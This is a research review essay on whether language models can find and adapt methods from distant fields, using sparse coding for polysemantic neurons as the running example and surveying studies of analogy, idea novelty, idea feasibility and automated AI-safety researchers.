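*Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (Kargupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer procedure called Idea-Catalyst. It divides a problem into research questions, searches the home field to see which remain open, and restates the open ones without technical terms. For example, a question about when an AI system should defer to its user becomes "When should control be exercised versus withheld?" Idea-Catalyst then searches distant fields for answers, drops any field where most of the retrieved papers are irrelevant, and generates and ranks ideas based on the rest.

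They ran it with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on 400 problems from papers that had drawn on another discipline. For each problem, the search covered only papers from before the original paper's publication year, but this did not restrict what Qwen had learned in training. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each top-ranked idea with the one in the original paper. In one baseline, Qwen chose source fields freely. The other, guided retrieval, started with papers from the problem's home field and prompted Qwen to look far from that field.

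| Method | Preferred to the real idea for novelty | For usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 14% | 36% | 31% |
| Guided retrieval | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Idea-Catalyst | 83% | 66% | 71% |

The paper's main result is a 21% relative gain in novelty over guided retrieval, averaged over the top one, two and three ideas, or about 15 percentage points. But most of the improvement over free choice came from the simpler guided method, and the extra steps did not make the top idea more useful. Removing the division into questions lowered the top idea's novelty only from 83% to 82%, though it reduced its usefulness to 61%.

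The judge rated a 14-billion-parameter model's idea more novel than the published paper's five times out of six, which seems implausible. Jiang found that a language model's novelty ratings favoured ideas that did worse when compared with later research, and the judge here may have a similar weakness. The comparison between methods is more informative than the comparison with the published papers.

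The fields that Qwen chose are easier to interpret than the judge's preferences. When it could choose freely, it drew on computer science 947 times in its top three ideas for the 400 problems, or at least 79% of the time. With guided retrieval and Idea-Catalyst, its choices were spread over psychology, biology, physics, linguistics and other fields. Qwen could evidently draw on those fields, but mostly did not without a procedure that directed it to them.

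### A narrow choice of fields, but a good use of them

Models show the same narrowness with everyday material. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, gave ten models short stories and metaphorical sentences and collected ten analogies for each. Even when the prompt asked for variety, the ten analogies fell into only about two groups of fields on average. Grok-4.5 had the widest range, with 3.5 groups. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", one model repeatedly used books and quiet rivers. Different models also often made similar choices, and Grok-4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlapped heavily.

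Changing how a model samples its words made its analogies more varied but somewhat worse. For the small Phi-4-mini, the sampling method that produced the most diverse analogies lowered the average quality from 4.3 to 3.8 out of 5. However, proverbs tend to elicit stock answers, and the study compared models with each other, not with people, who might also think of books first.

Models do better when an experimenter supplies the distant source. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for ten products, such as a backpack or a car. In one condition, they were given a randomly chosen source of inspiration for each product, such as a cactus or a pickle, and in the other they started from an unmet user need. A model reworded all 2,800 ideas in a uniform style, and about 900 other people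 then rated them.

A random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93 out of 5. The models' ideas were more original than people's in both conditions, but a random source didn't make them more original on average. Both people and models had more original ideas when the source was further from the product, as measured by comparing their Wikipedia articles. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gained nothing across all pairs, but gained 0.12 points on the more distant half and 0.24 on the most distant tenth. Liu, Dubova and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that models already reach moderately distant ideas unaided, so only a remote source helps.

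People and models also took different things from the source. Given a pickle and a car, many people proposed green, bumpy paint, while a model proposed a coating with tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. Given a cactus, people proposed a thorny backpack to deter thieves, while models proposed one that collects water from the air. On a scale from surface appearance to underlying mechanism, the models' ideas clustered near the mechanism end and most of the people's ideas near the appearance end. People's ideas tended to be more useful when they carried over more of the mechanism.

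This is encouraging for sparse coding, where a model must carry over the mechanism and ignore the cortex. But the first author did all the scoring, and the participants were members of the public inventing things for a study. Researchers who know both fields might do much better. The raters' standard was also originality, which correlated negatively with feasibility (−0.74). Drawing on a more distant field makes an idea more surprising, but this experiment doesn't show that it makes the idea more likely to be right.

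### Which step holds models back

The evidence suggests that finding the source field is the hardest step for models. When they choose the source themselves, they pick nearby fields or return to the same few, and ordinary search tools miss most of the papers that researchers actually borrowed from. Yang and Bing's search for inspirations also failed at this step. When the right paper is on a short list, a capable model usually picks it, and when models are given a distant source, they tend to use its mechanism. This ranking of the steps by difficulty is tentative, because models may have remembered some of the answers in the short-list tests and the product experiment had no right answer.

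Adapting the method is the least tested step. The lower ratings for coherence and reasonableness suggest that models have trouble with it, and the four biomedical examples that worked came from a favourable selection. None of these experiments tests whether a model, given a fitting method from a distant field, can make it work on a problem with a known answer. Toy networks with known features would allow such a test for sparse coding.

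It is uncertain how far the results extend to interpretability. The problems came from biomedicine, several areas of machine learning, product design, everyday language and, in Jung and colleagues' test, a wide range of sciences. A current model can also already explain sparse coding well, so "finding" it means proposing it at the right moment rather than locating an unfamiliar paper.

If finding the source field is the main obstacle, an exhaustive search could remove much of it. An experimenter could ask a model whether each of the 252 subfields in OpenAlex has a method that fits the problem. At the two cents per problem that Shen, Druckmann and Zou report for their analogy prompt, this would cost about five dollars. The search would certainly include neuroscience, the source of sparse coding. But if the model wrongly answered yes for only 5% of the other subfields, it would propose about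 a dozen unsuitable methods along with sparse coding, and it would still have to identify which proposal had structural fit.

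## Telling a recognized fit from a remembered paper

A model may pick sparse coding out of a dozen proposed methods because it recognizes that the method fits, or because it remembers that researchers used it. Psychologists faced a related difficulty in studying how people solve problems by analogy. Their experiments separate people who fail to notice a match from people who notice it but cannot use it.

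### Shared relations and shared appearance

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) gives rules for what an analogy carries over from a familiar subject to a new one. People pair up the objects in the two subjects, drop the objects' attributes and try to keep the relations between the objects. In "the hydrogen atom is like our solar system", the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet. People infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

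The analogy also leaves out some relations. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. According to Gentner, this is because people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, distance, attraction and motion constrain one another, while temperature doesn't affect the orbits.

The conditions for sparse coding also depend on one another. Because features outnumber neurons, their directions have to overlap, so many combinations of features could produce the same activations. The sparsest combination is usually the right one only because few features are present at a time. A model that has memorized a list of conditions may fail to predict how changing one affects the others.

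Gentner also separates analogy from other kinds of comparison. Applied to sparse coding, the distinctions look like this:

| Comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | From word vectors to a language model's activations |
| Analogy | Few | Many | From image patches to activations |
| Abstraction | Few | Many | From the general equation for sparse coding to activations |
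| Mere appearance | Many | Few | From cortical neurons to artificial neurons |

Unlike an analogy, an abstraction starts from a source that is already general, so there are no concrete details to leave behind. The first three rows can all lead to the same correct proposal, although only the second involves borrowing from vision research.

### The radiation problem

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story about a general attacking a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads to it, so the general splits the army into small groups that converge along different roads. The students then got a problem about a doctor who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different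 directions so that they meet at the tumour.

Only 8% of students solved the problem without the story, compared with 76% of those who read it and were told to try using it. In another experiment, students memorized the story and two unrelated ones for what they thought was a memory test. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 out of 12 solved the problem (92%), compared with 3 out of 15 (20%) without the hint. Both groups had remembered the story about equally well, so most of the students who got no hint knew what they needed but didn't notice that it was relevant.

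The groups were small, but Pedone et al. (2001) give a similar summary of this work and its 1983 follow-up. About 10% of people found the solution without a story, about 30% did after reading one, and roughly another 50% did after a hint. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that a gain from the hint shows that retrieval is an obstacle. People given the hint learn that something they read earlier may help, but not how it corresponds to the problem.

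People notice a match more easily when it is visible on the surface. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes an experiment in which people had to argue a case using a situation that paralleled a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% drew on the film, compared with 30% when it did not. Expertise helps people notice less visible matches. Liu, Dubova and colleagues cite a study that asked people what a floating balloon is like. Novices tended to name other things in the air, such as a kite, while geoscientists named other cases of something less dense rising, such as warm water in a cold sea.

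An experimenter could run the hint comparison on a language model. The model would first summarize three methods, including sparse coding, as if that were the whole task. It would then receive the problem about neurons that respond to cat faces and car fronts, with a hint in half of the runs. If it succeeded only with the hint, it could use the method but did not connect it to the problem unprompted. A third set of runs, without the summaries, would measure how often the model proposes sparse coding anyway. A current model would probably do so too often for the comparison to be informative, so the experimenter would have to disguise the problem or use a more recent one.

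Noticing a parallel can also lead people astray. In a further experiment, students first invented their own solutions to the general's problem. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 went on to suggest spreading the radiation over time. Only 3 of the other 21 did so. This copies the structure of the first answer but doesn't solve the medical problem, because the rays still affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. (The students had been told to write down every idea, so some may not have believed in it.)

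### Problems that memory alone should not solve

One way to block recall is to rename everything in the problem. *AInstein*, the test that turns landmark discoveries into puzzles, does this for AI research. For sparse coding, the item might read:

> A control room has 200 dials. Thousands of kinds of event can happen in the plant, and each kind moves many dials in its own fixed pattern, though the strength varies. Only a few kinds happen in any minute, and their effects add up. Nobody has a list of the kinds. The task is to work out their patterns from a year of readings, taken once per minute.

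A model that has only learned to associate "polysemantic neurons" with "sparse autoencoders" can't rely on that association here, though it might still recognize the old problem that the dials stand for. A harder version would give the model only the fact that each dial responds to unrelated events, and let it ask about the conditions that sparse coding needs.

A second design changes one condition so that the known method stops fitting. Here, the item could be changed so that about half of the kinds of event are under way in any given minute, at widely varying strengths. Too many combinations of events would then explain the same readings, as in the three-feature example, and the sparsest one would usually be wrong. A good answer would be to drop sparse coding and ask for different data, such as readings from a time when the plant was nearly idle.

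This item needs careful wording. If it said that nine in ten kinds of event are always under way, each at a fixed strength, a model could take the readings with every event running as the baseline and look for the few events that are missing. Sparse coding would then work because the absences are sparse, but a judge with a simple answer key would wrongly count the proposal as a false alarm.

The experimenter could instead reduce the kinds of event to 150, fewer than there are dials. Independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, may then be enough if the events occur independently. A model that understood the problem should mention that the large dictionary is no longer necessary. The experimenter has to run both the original and the altered item to use the ratio of hits to false alarms to measure how well the model tells them apart.

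Decoys make it harder to choose by topic or popularity. For polysemantic neurons, the model could choose from a list like this:

| Method | Why it is tempting | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | It describes signals as sums of a few elements | It fits if the layer is in superposition |
| Spike sorting | Neuroscientists use it when one electrode picks up several cells | It normally assigns each pulse to one cell, so it does not split an activation into several features |
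| Lesion studies | They also come from neuroscience | Removing a neuron can show what depends on it but does not separate its meanings |
| Principal component analysis | It is familiar and easy to run | It cannot find more directions than there are neurons |
| Compressed sensing | It also relies on sparsity | It needs to know the directions in advance |

Choosing from a list of five methods is easier than proposing one, since a model can recognize a name it would never have proposed, and random guessing would be right one time in five. A useful variant replaces sparse coding, the correct answer, with "none of these". A model that then picks spike sorting was probably matching words such as "neuron" and "neuroscience".

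The most demanding design requires the model to map the method onto the network part by part, pairing neurons with pixels as described earlier. The model must also say where the correspondence fails and predict where the method will break. In the radiation problem, the analogy between the army and the rays fails at one point, because the mines threaten the army itself, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around them. Someone who carried every relation across would wrongly conclude that a strong ray is in danger.

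A model may recall the answer first and then construct a correct mapping, because many papers explain how sparse coding applies to networks. Predictions about a new case are harder to recall. Suppose a toy layer stores 1,000 features in 100 neurons. Under the compressed sensing rule, recovery requires roughly 46 neurons when ten features are active and 150 when fifty are, so a model that can apply the method should predict much better recovery with ten than with fifty. It might also predict that the method will find common features more easily than rare ones. The experimenter can check these predictions by building the toy data.

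### How models do when the problem changes

Researchers have used altered problems in a dispute over whether language models reason by analogy. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested GPT-3 on several kinds of puzzle. In one, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver must change "i j k l" the same way. In another, the solver fills in the last cell of a three-by-three grid of digits that follows hidden rules. GPT-3 did as well as or better than university students on most of the puzzles, but the students were clearly better at matching stories by causal structure.

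Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the radiation problem. When given only the problem, GPT-3 proposed injecting a radioactive source into the tumour. When first given the story about the general, it proposed the converging rays and correctly matched the army with the rays. It went back to the injection when two irrelevant stories were added, but proposed the converging rays again when told to consider the stories. People show the same pattern. But this was a handful of conversations about a famous problem, and texts that tell the general's story usually go on to give the medical solution, so the story could have prompted GPT-3 to recall that solution. Similar results with other source stories make recall less likely but don't rule it out, because those stories also came from a published study.

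In a different problem, GPT-3 had to plan how to move gumballs between two bowls. It identified all the main correspondences between the problem and a story about a genie, but could not produce a workable plan. Mapping one problem onto another is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a model can use the method.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that such tests could not show true reasoning about new problems, and altered the letter puzzles to use a made-up alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended this approach by moving up to 20 letters to new places in the alphabet or replacing the letters with symbols, and gave the solver the new order. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and did about equally well on each. GPT-4 averaged 45%, and its accuracy fell sharply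 on the unfamiliar alphabets. The gap was smaller on the hardest puzzles, where people scored 26% and GPT-4 scored 20%.

Their results for the digit grids are more revealing, because one change mattered and the other did not:

| | Original grids | Blank moved to a random cell | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

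GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine checks, so it had not misread the layout. The original format may have been unusually easy for a model trained to predict text, because the blank came at the end and the answer was simply the next piece of text. But if the models had just memorized digit puzzles, switching to symbols should have hurt them too. This comparison is imperfect because the symbol version left out puzzles in which the digits count up or down. The models seem to have learned something general about the rules that they could apply only in a familiar arrangement.

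Small details of presentation affected results on the story puzzles too. In Webb and colleagues' data, GPT-4 chose the right story 16 times out of 18 when it came first and 11 times when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right story often followed the original almost sentence by sentence, so a solver could pick it without comparing causes. When they rewrote the right stories to remove this clue, GPT-4's performance seemed to drop more than people's did.

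Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered the criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), which reports that language models can also solve puzzles with rearranged alphabets. The dispute is partly about whether a failure shows that a model missed the analogy, since a model may understand the analogy and still miscount in an unfamiliar alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell checked that the models could name the next or previous letter, but some puzzles need several steps. They also used simple prompts without step-by-step reasoning, so their scores are weak evidence about the reasoning models that came later.

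Models of that generation had trouble with decoys as well. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) cites a 2023 test with over 400 scientific analogies, in which GPT-4 and related models often chose answers that were close in meaning but wrong in structure. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a 2024 test on stories, in which models did well when surface and structure pointed to the same answer but struggled when the analogy was hidden.

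More recent models do better, though unevenly. Liu, Dubova and colleagues found that their models mostly carried over the structure of an inspiration source, and they list three studies, the latest from 2026, in which language models matched or outperformed people at analogy. In Jung and colleagues' search test, a 2026 model ranked the right paper first more often than not. Choosing an unusual field would not have been enough, because a third of the wrong papers shared a topic with the problem and another third shared a topic with the right paper but not with the problem. In Yang and Bing's test, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had much more trouble with wrong papers on related subjects than with random ones.

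In these 2026 results, the models chose among real papers, some of which they may have read about. The rearranged alphabets control for memory better but are far from research. The most direct test for sparse coding would be to combine the two by altering a real research problem until its published solution no longer fits.

### Whether language models can make the jump

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models lack an essential step in discovery, the abductive "jump" from experience to new premises. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a cause or a new rule that would explain it. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and induction infers a rule from many cases. Zahavy grants that models are good at deduction and induction but considers them structurally incapable of abduction.

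The main example is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity was so accurate that the only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Einstein arrived at his new premise, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, by imagining what a falling person would feel. Zahavy doubts that a model trained on text can run such a simulation and suggests giving AI systems interactive models of the physical world.

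This argument rests on one historical case and on how models are built, with no experiment on what they can do. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) address the question in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* with a test called Elenchos, which requires a model to infer the hidden hypothesis behind observed behaviour. As the title suggests, they are sceptical too.

Even if Zahavy is right about relativity, borrowing a method is a different task, because it requires matching a problem to a known method rather than inventing a new axiom. Zahavy's own classification supports this distinction, since it counts proposing a field theory of gravity by imitating Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism as deduction. Zahavy does expect that a model would struggle to think of trying this, because nothing seemed wrong with Newton's theory. Interpretability researchers in 2020, by contrast, knew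 that they could not make sense of many neurons and were looking for a remedy.

The proposal that superposition explains polysemantic neurons was an abductive step, but it came before interpretability researchers borrowed sparse coding. The proposal was in print by the end of 2020, so testing whether a model can make that step would require using an earlier cutoff and giving the model only the observations.

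A recent result in mathematics is evidence that AI can produce new ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open problem about how well computers can approximate the best solution to certain puzzles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. If the construction is new, the AI could not have recalled it from an earlier paper.

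The proof doesn't fully refute Zahavy, because Zahavy's proposal is for the physical sciences and a proof works from accepted axioms. But Zahavy also says that every field needs the jump, which mathematicians make by exploring formal systems and physicists by imagining falling bodies. If so, a new mathematical construction seems to be an example of the jump. Interpretability is closer to mathematics in this respect, since a network consists of numbers and an AI agent doesn't need a body to run experiments on it.

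### When a general pattern counts as recall

A model that passes all of these tests proposes sparse coding for the dials, withdraws it when the events are dense, rejects the decoys and predicts where recovery will fail. It could do all this by applying a general pattern learned from signal processing, something like "sparse coding works when signals overlap, few are active at a time and there are more sources than sensors". Textbooks and papers apply this pattern to sound, images and brain recordings. The model would then be using an abstraction in Gentner's sense, without any analogy to the visual cortex.

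One can call this recall, because the model has read the rule and the conditions under which it holds. On this view, the puzzle about dials is a familiar type of exercise, and changing the number of events only changes which textbook rule applies. Passing would show that the model knows signal processing, but it might do much worse with a method whose conditions nobody has written down as clearly.

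One reason to call it insight is that people work in the same way. Gick and Holyoak suggest that someone who meets several problems like the doctor's may form a general schema and solve new ones by applying it directly. Gentner's 2025 review mentions such schemas as a possible reason experts are better at retrieving cases that share only their structure with the current problem. It would be odd to credit the geoscientists with understanding because they have a general idea of buoyancy, but not a model that has a general idea of sparse signals.

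Part of the disagreement depends on how much of the answer the problem statement reveals. The rule describes how to handle overlapping signals, but it doesn't identify a neuron's response to cat faces and car fronts as a possible example.

Removing the general pattern from the model wouldn't tell us whether it recognized a fit or remembered a paper either, because the people who borrowed the method knew the pattern too. Bruno Olshausen knew sparse coding long before he helped apply it to BERT, and few people would describe his applying it there as recall.

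## How novel and feasible models' research ideas are

A proposal for an unsolved problem can't be checked against a known answer, so researchers usually ask experts to rate it. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large study of this kind. The model it used is now more than two years old, but several later studies build on its method and data.

### Blind ratings

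They recruited 49 researchers in natural-language processing to write one idea each, and 79 to review ideas (24 people did both, but never reviewed their own). The ideas had to concern prompting, or new ways of instructing a language model, and fit one of seven topics such as mathematics or social bias. Writers had ten days and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one idea on the same topic for every human idea. It retrieved up to 120 papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, and the agent ranked those in a tournament.

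To hide who wrote each idea, Si and colleagues had everyone use the same template and had a language model rewrite every idea in one style. In a small check, experts trying to tell the human ideas from the model's were right half the time, no better than guessing. The study also included a third set, for which the first author picked the agent's best ideas instead of using the agent's own ranking.

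| Average rating (1 to 10) | Human ideas | Model ideas, ranked by the agent | Model ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Model ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

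The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick out the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half put them on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. Agreement was 71.9% for submissions on language models to ICLR, a major conference where reviewers see finished experiments. With 298 reviews, the averages in the table can still be informative, but the rating of any single idea is weak evidence of its quality. A retrodiction test that relied on a few expert ratings to decide whether an unmatched proposal was good would have the same problem.

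The reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.73 with novelty but only 0.10 with feasibility, so someone who selected ideas by overall score would mostly pick ideas that seemed new.

### After researchers carried out the ideas

A follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ratings predicted how the ideas would fare when carried out. It randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 19 from people and 24 from the model. The researchers each spent about 100 hours on average carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

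| Average rating (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure. After execution, the model's ideas scored below the human ideas, but the difference was not significant on any measure when each project was counted once, so it is safer to conclude only that the model's initial lead disappeared.

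Luck in the first ratings may explain part of the fall. On expected effectiveness, the model ideas that researchers carried out had started about half a point above the average for all model ideas, and the human ideas they carried out had started about a quarter of a point below the average for all human ideas. If those gaps were entirely noise, they would account for about 0.75 of the 1.8-point difference between the two declines. Noise of this kind cannot explain the result for novelty, because both groups had started close to their averages.

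The drop in novelty scores is odd, since running an experiment doesn't change whether somebody has published the idea before. Reviewers of the finished projects spent longer on each one (53 minutes, compared with 32 for the ideas alone) and saw the full method, so they may have recognized more of it from earlier work.

The fall in the other ratings is easier to explain. Reviewers who saw only an idea often assumed that it would work, and one wrote that the score depended entirely on how the experiments turned out. Once there were results, nearly all reviewers considered them, along with missing baselines and computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned earlier. Six of the model's ideas called for large panels of human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

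Most of the ideas were feasible in this report's sense. The researchers abandoned only one project because its idea was too vague to carry out, though Si and colleagues had asked for ideas that would fit into three months. But feasibility is only weak evidence that a method suits the problem, and the model's ideas had looked better suited than they were. Ratings before and after execution were only weakly correlated, so the first reviewers were not very good at predicting which ideas would succeed.

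More recent models seem to have a similar weakness. In Zhong and colleagues' blind review, model proposals came closest to the 2026 papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. But the ideas in published papers have already held up in experiments, which gives them an advantage in expected success regardless of who had the idea.

### Ideas that were already in print

Reviewers who score an idea's novelty may not know the paper that the idea repeats. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that model-written research was copied and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' agent, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by an automated system called The AI Scientist.

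The experts scored overlap from 1 (completely original) to 5 (each part of the method corresponds to a part of one or two closely related papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. Authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%). The share rises to 36% if it includes cases whose authors could not be reached.

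One of the confirmed cases was an example from the 2024 study, a proposal for measuring how uncertain a language model is about its answers. It matched a 2023 paper step by step, but used the term "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The 2024 study's reviewers had not noticed the match.

The 24% has a wide margin of error (about 14% to 37%), and the instructions may have pushed the experts towards finding overlap. In four cases, the earlier papers' authors lowered the score by two points or more. The study also had no comparison group. Human proposals written in ten days might overlap with earlier papers too, but nobody has searched them the same way.

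Gupta and Pruthi call the confirmed cases plagiarism, but an overlap does not show how the model produced the idea. The experts considered only papers from before the model's training cutoff, so those papers could have been in its training data. The model could also have produced an obvious method independently. A correct answer in a retrodiction test is ambiguous in the same way. A perfect hit would score 5 against the historical paper on the experts' scale, but it would be a discovery only if that paper was not in the model's training data.

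Automatic checks for overlap worked poorly. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether other tools could detect the copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized the copy 89% of the time when it was given both the proposal and its source. It succeeded 51% of the time when it had to find the source through a search engine for papers, and 1.3% of the time when it relied on memory alone. Two other tools, including the commercial service Turnitin, caught none of the 36 proposals tried on them. The obstacle was finding the right paper, as it was in the experiments on borrowing. The low success rate from memory also means that a model's assurance that an idea is new is almost no evidence that it is.

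### Why a novelty score misjudges a borrowed method

A method borrowed from another field is old in that field by definition. What is new is its use on the problem. A reviewer who asks whether the method has appeared before will mark down a good borrowing, while a reviewer who knows only the home field may give full marks to any unfamiliar technique. Suppose a model had made these proposals about polysemantic neurons at the end of 2020:

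| Proposal | Is the method new? | Is its use on this problem new? | Is it apt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding of a layer's activations | No | Yes | Yes, if the layer is in superposition |
| Fitting epidemic curves to the activations | No | Almost certainly | No |
| Principal component analysis of the activations | No | No | No |
| The same analysis, renamed "resonance axes" | It looks new | It looks new | No |

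An expert who searched by method would find Olshausen and Field's papers and might give sparse coding a 5 for overlap, the same score as a copied proposal. Gupta and Pruthi's scale limits that score to "closely related" papers, so sparse coding might not get a 5, but the expert would have to decide whether 1990s vision research is closely related to interpretability. A reviewer who judged by vocabulary would make the opposite error and rate the last proposal above the third, although they are identical.

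A better check is to search for the method and the problem together to see whether anyone has already combined them. Invented names should be removed before the search, for instance by having someone restate the proposal as a list of operations. Even then, sparse coding and the epidemic curves would both pass as new, and the only difference between them would be whether the method's structure fits the problem.

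Using a language model to score the ideas does not clearly help. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. In Jiang's test with hidden papers, ideas that a model rated as more novel tended to resemble later work that was less successful.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

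Models do much better when they can try their ideas and see a score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on agents at Anthropic that worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. All ten already had public benchmarks.

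For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitoring model then checked the code, and the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks by measuring how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method closed. If any benchmark showed no improvement, the total score was zero. The agents could read one another's results before trying again.

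Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a reward) of that distance. All ten also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held up in larger models and in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke the behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and the experimenters implemented their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

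The comparison favoured the agents in several ways, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat it as a direct contest. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 methods. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the small model's general abilities. Some of those ideas might have needed only an adjustment that the researchers had no chance to make. The check on general abilities was also fairly loose. The small models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by around 10 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods still passed.

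In a second experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were about the same, so a researcher's suggestion had no measurable benefit for this kind of work, perhaps because the agents could find a good direction by trying several.

The agents mostly tried standard methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods followed the same published approach, and on power-seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. When two additional agents could submit only methods that a judging model rated novel enough, the winning methods' novelty scores rose from about 40 to about 65 out of 100, well above those of the human ideas. Their benchmark scores were as good or better, but in the simulated conversations the more novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.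 So the agents could produce more unusual ideas when required to, though the novelty scores have the weaknesses of any that a model assigns.

### Choosing between safety proposals

Without a benchmark, current models are poor judges of research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, also August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions based on real research projects, such as how to prepare for attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

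At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different views about whether a technique would work or what matters. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

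Claude Fable 5 scored highest, matching the labels on 60% of the pairs, and most other models were close to 50%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about ten percentage points, which is too much to rank the models. But even the highest score was well below the estimate for researchers.

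Part of the problem was that when two proposals answered the same question, models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 by 17 percentage points. In a retrodiction test, a model choosing among candidate methods for polysemantic neurons may likewise favour whichever description repeats the problem statement.

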